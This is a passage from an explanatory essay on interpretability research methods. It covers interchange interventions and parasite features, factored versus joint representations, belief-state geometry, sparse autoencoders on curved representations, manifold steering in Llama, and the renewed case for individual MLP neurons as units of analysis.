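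They still differ over which states of the network an explanation should cover. Wu and colleagues want to explain how the network responds to the swaps that researchers make, including those that put it into states no input produces. Makelov and colleagues want to explain runs without intervention. I think the second aim is the relevant one for a claim about mediation, which concerns how the input affects the output in an ordinary run. In such runs, a and b always cancel, and the output would be the same if the network had neither h1 nor h2. But Wu and colleagues are right that a null-space test can't define a genuine pathway.

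Parasite features are harder to defend as an alternative description of the same algorithm. In the three-unit network, h1 and h3 both carry x, so a swap along a at least changes the output to match the property it transfers. But in the gender example, the map joins two different properties. Sutter and colleagues treat dormant pathways as a special case of parasite features. The discriminative direction need not be in the null space, because the model may use it for something else, such as choosing between "he" and "she". The steering direction need not be dormant either. A swap may therefore produce a state the network also reaches on other inputs, so checking for unusual activations won't always reveal a parasite feature.

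### Evidence that would settle a particular case

Testing on new inputs is the obvious first step. It exposed the memorised names in the random Pythia model, but only when the names themselves were new, not just the sentences around them.

Parasite features can pass even a strict version of this test. Sutter and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding. Overall, the sentiment is" and trained a map to make the topic control the sentiment, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives that had not appeared in training, swapping the topic still made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The model normally judges sentiment from the adjectives, but the map had learned a general connection between two directions, so it also worked on new words. Good generalisation therefore shows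 that a map hasn't merely memorised its training data, but doesn't show that the network makes the same connection.

Testing the map on a random network shows how much of the accuracy the map can produce by itself. If a map scores 95% on a trained network and 90% on the same network with random weights, most of its success doesn't depend on what the network learned. Both tests should use the same kind of map, amount of training data and train-test split. But a low score on the random network doesn't rule out a parasite feature, because the steering direction may exist only after training.

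Researchers also need to test the method on the trained network with target outputs from hypotheses known to be false. If it succeeds equally well with these, its success with the favoured hypothesis is little evidence that the network uses the proposed pathway. The experiment in which a carry changed the answer by 7 is a good model because it changed only the hypothesis and kept the network, layer, inputs and map the same. Such controls require only a new set of target outputs, so researchers could run them routinely.

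Researchers can also split a successful direction into the part that separates the inputs and the part that changes the output. They can swap each part individually, then swap the whole subspace that contains both. In the gender and three-unit network examples, swapping the combined direction changes the output, but swapping the whole subspace has no effect. The same pattern appeared in GPT-2's MLP. This pattern is a warning sign that the network may not use the direction, but it isn't proof, because swapping the whole subspace may also transfer other information that counteracts a genuine effect.

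The remaining question is what to claim after such tests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many interpretability papers make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which distinguishes associations, the effects of interventions, and what would have happened in a particular case. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

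- If a probe predicts refusal from a layer, one can say that refusal is decodable there. One can't say that the layer computes it.
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, one can say that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. One can't say that it has revealed *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will work on new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.
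- If a change to the activations would have made the model refuse one particular harmful request, one can say so about that run. Extending the claim to other requests requires a model of how the mechanism works.

Joshi and colleagues add that even the right kind of evidence may fit several explanations. They compare this to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised, that can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, swapping or ablating one direction at a time can't distinguish h3 from (h1 + h2)/√2, but swapping h1 and h2 together can. Researchers should therefore say which explanations their experiments have ruled out and which they haven't. For the carried 1 in Llama, the swaps support the claim that a linear map can use the presence of a carry to change the answer by 10, but not the claim that Llama uses this route when it adds.

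## What happens when information is distributed or entangled

Every criterion so far starts from a candidate mediator that one can change without changing the rest of the activations. Researchers disagree about whether networks contain such separable parts. Some have found separate subspaces for different parts of the world, while others have found curved or mixed structures that no single direction can describe. Since October 2026, several have argued that the individual neuron is a good unit of analysis, though much of the field had given up on it.

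### Spread over every neuron but still separable

Suppose two neurons store an object's colour c (−1 for red, +1 for blue) and its shape s (−1 for a square, +1 for a circle) as

h1 = (c + s)/√2
h2 = (c − s)/√2.

Both neurons depend on both properties, so the representation is distributed. A red square gives (−√2, 0) and a blue circle gives (√2, 0), so copying h1 from the blue circle to the red square changes both colour and shape, and copying h2 changes nothing. The representation is also factorised, because the properties separate along new axes, as they did in the earlier network that combined two statements. Here the new axes are at 45° to the old ones. The value of (h1 + h2)/√2 equals c and that of (h1 − h2)/√2 equals s, so swapping the first changes only the colour.

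People often take neurons that respond to several things as evidence of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly orthogonal directions. The example contains no superposition because it has two features and two neurons. The research note *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists orthogonal features that don't line up with neurons as one of three ways to get neurons that respond to several things without superposition. The other two are features that the network represents non-linearly, and representations of combinations that don't break down into features at all.

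A joint representation is of the last kind. Suppose four units stand for red square, red circle, blue square and blue circle, and exactly one of them is 1. Rotating these axes gives, up to scale, the coordinates 1, c, s and cs, where c is the colour and s is the shape, each coded as +1 or −1. A linear probe can still read the colour perfectly. But changing the colour also changes cs, raising or lowering it depending on the shape, so no subspace captures the full effect of colour without also depending on shape.

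Suppose we replace only the colour coordinate of a red square, (1, 0, 0, 0), with that of a blue square, (0, 0, 1, 0). The result is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which no object produces. If the later layers add up the two units for blue objects, the total is 1 and the network treats the object as blue. If they respond to every unit above 0.4, the network behaves as if a red square, a blue square and a blue circle were all present. Even with a perfect probe for colour, whether the swap works depends on how the later layers read the units.

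### What is lost by storing each part separately

A network is often uncertain about the world, so it may need to store probabilities. Two binary variables A and B have four possible combinations. Their probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers describe any joint distribution. If A and B are independent, two numbers are enough, because P(A, B) = P(A)P(B). For instance, if P(A = 1) = 0.7 and P(B = 1) = 0.2, both variables are 1 with probability 0.14.

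Now suppose A and B are always equal, and are both 0 or both 1 with even odds. The separate probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, the same as for two unrelated fair coins. Multiplying them gives each of the four combinations a probability of ¼, when two of them really have ½ and the others never happen. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the loss:

½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) + ½ log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit.

The missing bit is all the information A contains about B. If a network kept only the separate probabilities, it would still assign B even odds when given A = 1.

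Storing two binary variables separately rather than jointly saves only one number, but the saving grows quickly with more variables. Ten variables with three values each need 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 numbers jointly and only 20 separately. A network with a few thousand dimensions couldn't hold the joint description even if it were more accurate.

### Predictive vectors

Shai and colleagues used this trade-off to predict the shape of a network's activations. They treat text as the output of a hidden process that changes state and emits a token at each step. To predict the next tokens as well as possible, a network needs to remember only what the context reveals about the future, which they collect in a *predictive vector*. For an ordinary hidden Markov model, this vector contains the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and is also called a belief state.

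For each token x there is a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entries give the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting x. To update the predictive vector η after seeing x, one multiplies it by the matrix and rescales the result so that it adds up to 1:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. One of their examples is a process with two states that emits a 0 only when it moves from the second state to the first. Let each state have an even chance of switching at every step. The initial vector is (½, ½). After a 0, it becomes (1, 0), because the process must now be in the first state. After a 1 it becomes (⅓, ⅔), and after a second 1 it becomes (¼, ¾). Every context corresponds to a point on the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). With three states the points lie in a triangle, and with more states they lie in the equivalent shape in higher dimensions, a simplex.

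Now let two such processes run side by side, and give each pair of outputs its own token: A for 00, B for 01, C for 10 and D for 11. After the token C, the first process has the vector (⅓, ⅔) and the second has (1, 0). The joint vector consists of the products of their entries, (⅓, 0, ⅔, 0). Mathematicians write this as η₁ ⊗ η₂. If every token's matrix is also a product of one matrix per process, then

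(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂).

A joint vector that starts as a product therefore remains one after every token, so the network can update each factor separately without computing the joint vector. Factoring loses no information when the factors are conditionally independent, because multiplying them recovers the joint vector. In terms of the screening-off criterion, the tokens seen so far screen off each factor from the others. The factors can still influence one another, but only through outputs that the token reveals.

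### Five hidden factors in a small transformer

Shai and colleagues trained transformers on the combined output of five processes to find out which geometry the models learn. Three of the processes were hidden Markov models, each with three states and three possible outputs. The other two came from a more general class, each with three-dimensional predictive vectors and four possible outputs. Each of the 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations of outputs got an arbitrary number as its token, so nothing in the training data indicated that a token had five parts.

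Each factor's vector has three entries that add up to a fixed total, so it varies in two dimensions. The factored representation needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while the joint one needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242, of which 135 would account for 95% of its variance.

Training reduced the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance in the residual stream from about 100 to 11. Linear regression recovered the predictive vectors of all five factors from the activations, but as Shai and colleagues note, it would have done so for either geometry. They therefore also varied one factor's outputs at a time, keeping the others fixed, and found the dimensions along which the activations changed. The dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, and the combined space had 12, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly. They were already separate in the token embeddings, before the first layer.

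The main network's residual stream had 120 dimensions, too few for the joint representation, so that network alone couldn't show whether training favours a factored representation. Networks with 480 dimensions had plenty of room for the joint representation but still learned a factored one.

In a second experiment, the five processes formed a chain in which each one depended on those above it. This made the factors correlated, but they were still conditionally independent given the tokens, and the networks again learned a factored representation.

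Shai and colleagues studied a case where factoring reduces accuracy, by replacing each token, with probability ε, with one chosen at random. An example with two coins shows why this noise entangles the factors. Suppose a message reports both coins but is random half the time, and it reads "heads, heads". Two heads now have a probability of 0.625, and each of the other three combinations has 0.125. Each coin separately has a 0.75 chance of being heads, so two heads would have a probability of 0.5625 if the coins were independent. The true probability is higher because the uncertainty about both coins comes partly from whether the message was genuine, and a genuine message is right about both.

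At every noise level tested, the networks' representations first shrank to about ten dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With ε = 0.2, the representations stayed close to the factored geometry throughout training, but with more noise they later spread into more dimensions and the networks predicted better. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards factoring.

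Networks may learn the separate probabilities first because these provide most of the improvement, whether or not the architecture favours them. In the coin example, the message provides 0.45 bits of information about the coins, and the separate probabilities keep 0.38 bits. Recurrent networks also gave results closer to the factored prediction, though less cleanly as they grew wider, so the tendency isn't unique to transformers.

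The geometry could be predicted only because the data were synthetic, generated by a known process. Using synthetic data also limits what the results show about language. The factors were few, fixed and known in advance, and most sequences were eight tokens long. Each factor's predictive vector also corresponded exactly to the probabilities of its next output, so the experiment can't distinguish a belief about a hidden state from a forecast of the next token. Shai and colleagues expect large models to be under even more pressure to factor, because the joint description of a rich world would be too large to fit in the model. That is plausible, but a large model could also factor some parts of the world and leave others entangled. Their measurements describe where the activations vary, and it would take interventions to show that later layers use the five subspaces separately.

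### Probes and ablation

Probes can't distinguish the two geometries. In the small example, a linear probe decodes colour without error both from the two mixed neurons and from the four units for combinations.

Ablation results depend on what one removes. Removing the colour direction from the two mixed neurons erases colour and preserves shape. Setting the neuron h1 to zero instead makes red squares and blue circles identical, but leaves blue squares and red circles unchanged. If the four objects are equally common, the best possible accuracy falls from 100% to 75% for both colour and shape. This drop shows that h1 is moderately important for both, but gives little information about how the network stores either.

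In the four-unit representation, removing the colour coordinate leaves s and cs. When all four objects are equally common, neither is correlated with colour, so a linear probe trained in the usual way does no better than chance and the ablation would pass Jiang's refit check. But c = s × cs, so a later non-linear layer could still compute the colour exactly. If the behaviour survived, one might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use colour. Refitting with a non-linear probe would show that colour can still be recovered.

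A direction may not even have a single meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, challenges the common assumptions that adding more of a direction strengthens one concept and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Using gradient descent, he found one direction that steered a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was writing with negative sentiment. He also found two directions that steered towards different tasks, but whose sum steered towards a third, unrelated task.

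One could object that Hewitt searched for these directions because they behave oddly, and that directions found by averaging real activations may behave better. He replies that average activations are also unnatural, and that directions found by gradient descent usually steer better. He accepts that some directions may still work in the simple way. His experiments test how a model responds to interventions, so like the flexible maps in the previous section, they don't reveal which directions it uses in ordinary runs. They do show that testing a direction at one strength doesn't establish what it does at another.

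### Sparse autoencoders on curved representations

Sparse autoencoders are built on the assumption that a concept is a direction and its strength is a distance along it. Many concepts seem to have a different shape. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) plotted activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for prompts that differed in one quantity, such as age, temperature, day or colour. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, with similar values next to each other. The researchers call these shapes manifolds, a mathematical term for spaces that look flat from close enough, but say it is still an open question whether the strict definition fits.

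An autoencoder can represent such a shape in two ways. The days of the week, for example, lie on a loop. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small group of features spans the space that contains the whole loop. The same features are active for every day, and their relative strengths give the position on the loop. In tiling, each feature responds to one stretch of the loop, so there might be one feature for Monday and another for Tuesday. Both can reconstruct the activations accurately.

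They proved a condition under which capture is possible. Suppose the shape fits into k dimensions and exactly k features span them. If the cosine similarity between any two features' directions is below 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error is small enough, an ideal sparse decoder will use those k features for every point on the shape. The similarity limit is ⅓ for two dimensions and ⅕ for three. A trained autoencoder's encoder isn't ideal, so it may miss a solution that exists.

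They then built 128-dimensional artificial activations by adding together a few known shapes, and trained autoencoders with 512 features on them. The autoencoders captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, they split each shape among unrelated groups of features. With more, many redundant features responded to each point and no small group described the shape, which they call dilution. Autoencoders trained on real language models tended towards a similar mixture of the two solutions.

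This affects any test that intervenes on one feature. If the days are tiled, ablating the Monday feature removes one stretch of the loop and leaves the model's representation of the other days intact. Steering with that feature can push the activation off the loop instead of along it. Bhalla and colleagues think this explains several disappointing results with autoencoders, including features that change from one training run to the next, because a loop can be tiled in many equally good ways.

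One can partly repair the problem afterwards by grouping features that tend to occur together or to exclude each other. On the artificial data, this recovered all the types of shape without labels. The method is less reliable in real models, where some features respond to several unrelated things.

### Looking for belief states in a language model

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked in Gemma 2 9B for the simplexes that belief-state theory predicts. If a model is unsure which of three situations it is in, its activations should lie in a triangle, with a corner for each situation and mixtures in between. But three features that each respond to a different kind of text can also produce a triangle without representing any mixture.

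Levinson first tested the procedure on a small transformer trained on a five-part process with 432 tokens. The procedure recovered all five factors without having them as input, with an average R² of 0.61. For Gemma, he took the 16,384 features of a published autoencoder for layer 20, grouped those with similar output directions, and fitted a simplex to each group. Thirteen groups looked promising, nearly all of them fitted by triangles. As a comparison, he grouped features at random, and three of these groups passed the same screening.

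The main test was whether a point's position in the simplex predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Three of the 13 groups passed for points near the corners and four for points in the interior, where a mixture should matter most. Five groups passed at least one version, and none of the three random groups did. This comparison is weak, because if random groups passed as often as the real ones (5 times in 13), all three would still fail about 23% of the time.

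For the causal test, Levinson steered the model towards each corner and had another model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. The real groups scored between 0.12 and 0.42 and the random ones between 0.15 and 0.36, so steering hardly distinguished them. The highest-scoring group seems to track grammatical person. Steering between third and first person succeeded 67% of the time in one direction and 43% in the other. This group had passed the prediction test only near the corners. In the interior, its best single feature predicted better than the position did.

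The steering experiment excluded all four groups that passed in the interior, because the descriptions of their corners weren't reliable enough to judge the results. The best predictive evidence and the best causal evidence therefore come from different groups. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, and they don't establish whether Gemma uses belief states of this kind.

### Steering along a curve and steering in a straight line

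If a representation is curved, an intervention that moves activations in a straight line leaves the curve. For example, if the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the interior, and its midpoint is only 22% as far from the centre as the days are. Moving along the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two routes in Llama 3.1 8B. The model answered questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar questions about months, letters and ages. For each possible answer, they averaged the layer 28 activations and the model's output probabilities, then drew a smooth curve through each set of averages. For days, both curves formed a loop. The probability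 curve did so because the model gives the days next to its answer most of the remaining probability.

They then moved the activation from one answer's average to another's in 50 steps and recorded the output at each step. Along the curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle it sometimes went to unrelated words.

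The table gives three comparisons. The first is the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve. The second is how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering, where lower is better. The third comes from a search for activations that would move the output along its own curve. It measures how well the route found by the search matched the activation curve, as an R². The straight-line figure is the match for a straight route.

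| Task | Correlation: curve | Correlation: straight | Straying: curve | Straying: straight | Match: route found | Match: straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The steering result partly follows from how the curve was fitted. Between Monday and Thursday, the curve passes through or near the average activation for Wednesday, where one would expect the model to answer "Wednesday". The backwards search is stronger evidence, since it started from the outputs. But Wurgaft and colleagues restricted it to 32 dimensions of the space in which they had fitted the curve, so it couldn't have found a very different route outside them.

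The experiments also covered two-dimensional shapes. When the model read a long random walk between arbitrary words on a hidden 5 × 5 grid, its activations formed a curved sheet with the same layout. Steering along the sheet could change the horizontal position without changing the vertical one, so the two coordinates were separable even though the sheet was curved. Steering in a straight line again caused jumps. In a separate network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley, steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line produced blurred or ambiguous cars.

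When a representation uses several coordinates, a replacement test should swap all of them. If Monday is at (1, 0) on the circle, Thursday is at about (−0.90, 0.43). Replacing both of Monday's coordinates with Thursday's turns Monday into Thursday, but replacing only the first gives (−0.90, 0), a point inside the circle that belongs to no day. An experimenter who swapped only one coordinate might see a weak or erratic effect and conclude that the model doesn't use the representation. The actual experiments replaced the whole activation at the chosen place, so they don't show that the circle alone carries the answer.

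### The case for individual neurons

The studies above look for shapes and directions in the residual stream, while other researchers study the neurons in a transformer's MLPs. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Interpretability researchers largely abandoned neurons as units of analysis because many seemed to respond to unrelated things.

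In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. He is a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped make the original case for superposition. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. He preliminarily estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

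Cammarata thinks that much of what looked like arbitrary mixing happens when a neuron for one concept comes to detect related ones. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He re-examined the early image model that had convinced many people that superposition occurs. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, which he now says detected a V shape common to both. Almost no neurons in that model's last layer had been interpretable, but he found that 99% to 100% were in a model with the same size and training data and later improvements to the architecture.

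The estimate depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to voyages in general and to steam engines, which could count as one job or several. Cammarata acknowledges this and warns against treating the percentage as precise. According to the same summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

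Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided more systematic evidence in November with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many MLPs. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen MLPs to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. This result bears most directly on mediation because it tests whether the description covers what the rest of the network uses from the neuron.

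inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the first of these tests to 23 open models. With the same permitted rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The original experiment had also left one MLP that is always active untouched. Counting it, the Qwen model kept about 18% of its active neurons. These results don't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. They do mean that an explanation made of readable neurons may have hundreds of thousands of parts for a single token.

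*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output, whereas earlier work mostly examined what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This does not show that each neuron contributes only one concept, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions.

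They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent related concepts. This suggests that fact recall is distributed but readable. If so, a single neuron would rarely be the mediator, and measuring neurons one at a time would be complicated by the interactions described earlier. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

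Other evidence favours neurons over autoencoders but doesn't show that neurons are the best possible unit. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that circuits built from MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from autoencoder features. However, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image classifier AlexNet, the directions of greatest variation gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. This result may not hold for other models, because AlexNet is old and Cammarata attributes the messiness of early image models to their architecture.

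### Evidence that would decide between the views

Researchers may disagree partly because they study different parts of the network. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) suggests that models compress many features into nearly orthogonal directions in the residual stream, but not in their MLP neurons. The residual stream needs compression more because every layer shares it, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. A transformer also applies its non-linear function to each MLP neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special role that no axis of the residual stream has.

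Tracing a path from readable neurons at one place to entangled directions at the next would still be a problem. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out that even perfectly interpretable components have to communicate through the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than there are components. Some pairs therefore have strong connections that do nothing useful, or that join components which are never active together. A strong weight between two interpretable neurons therefore doesn't prove that one acts through the other.

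The views are also compatible if the MLP neurons tile a loop, with each neuron mainly representing one day of the week. A model that adds days could still depend on the order of the days around the loop, which no single neuron represents. Counting the neurons that mainly represent one thing therefore won't settle which unit mediates a behaviour.

A direct comparison would take one variable in one model and swap it between inputs using k neurons, k learned directions, or k axes from a random rotation of the same layer. Each method would need the same training data and should be scored on new inputs, including its effect on other properties. If the neurons did as well as the learned directions and much better than the random axes, there would be little reason to rotate the layer. If the learned directions did far better, and still did so under the controls for flexible maps, neurons would be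 the wrong unit for that variable, even if they were easy to describe.

Researchers could tell a factorised representation from a joint one by looking at the activation after a swap. If colour has its own subspace, a red square that receives the colour of a blue square should end up close to the activation of a real blue square. In the four-unit example, it ends up at (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5), whereas a real blue square is at (0, 0, 1, 0). The output is less reliable evidence, because later layers may combine two properties that the network stores separately, which would make the effect of changing one depend on the other.

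The most informative cases would be those in which storing two properties separately loses the connection between them. Suppose a model reads that Anna and Ben have the same kind of pet, either a cat or a dog, and later that Anna's pet barks. If it stored only a separate probability for each pet, it could not infer from those alone that Ben's is also a dog. A correct answer about Ben's pet wouldn't prove that the model had stored the connection, since attention lets a transformer go back to the earlier sentence. One would have to block that route, or look for the correlation in the activations before the barking is mentioned. Shai and colleagues' networks eventually learned such correlations when the training data made them useful enough, so the same model may well store some pairs of properties jointly and others separately.
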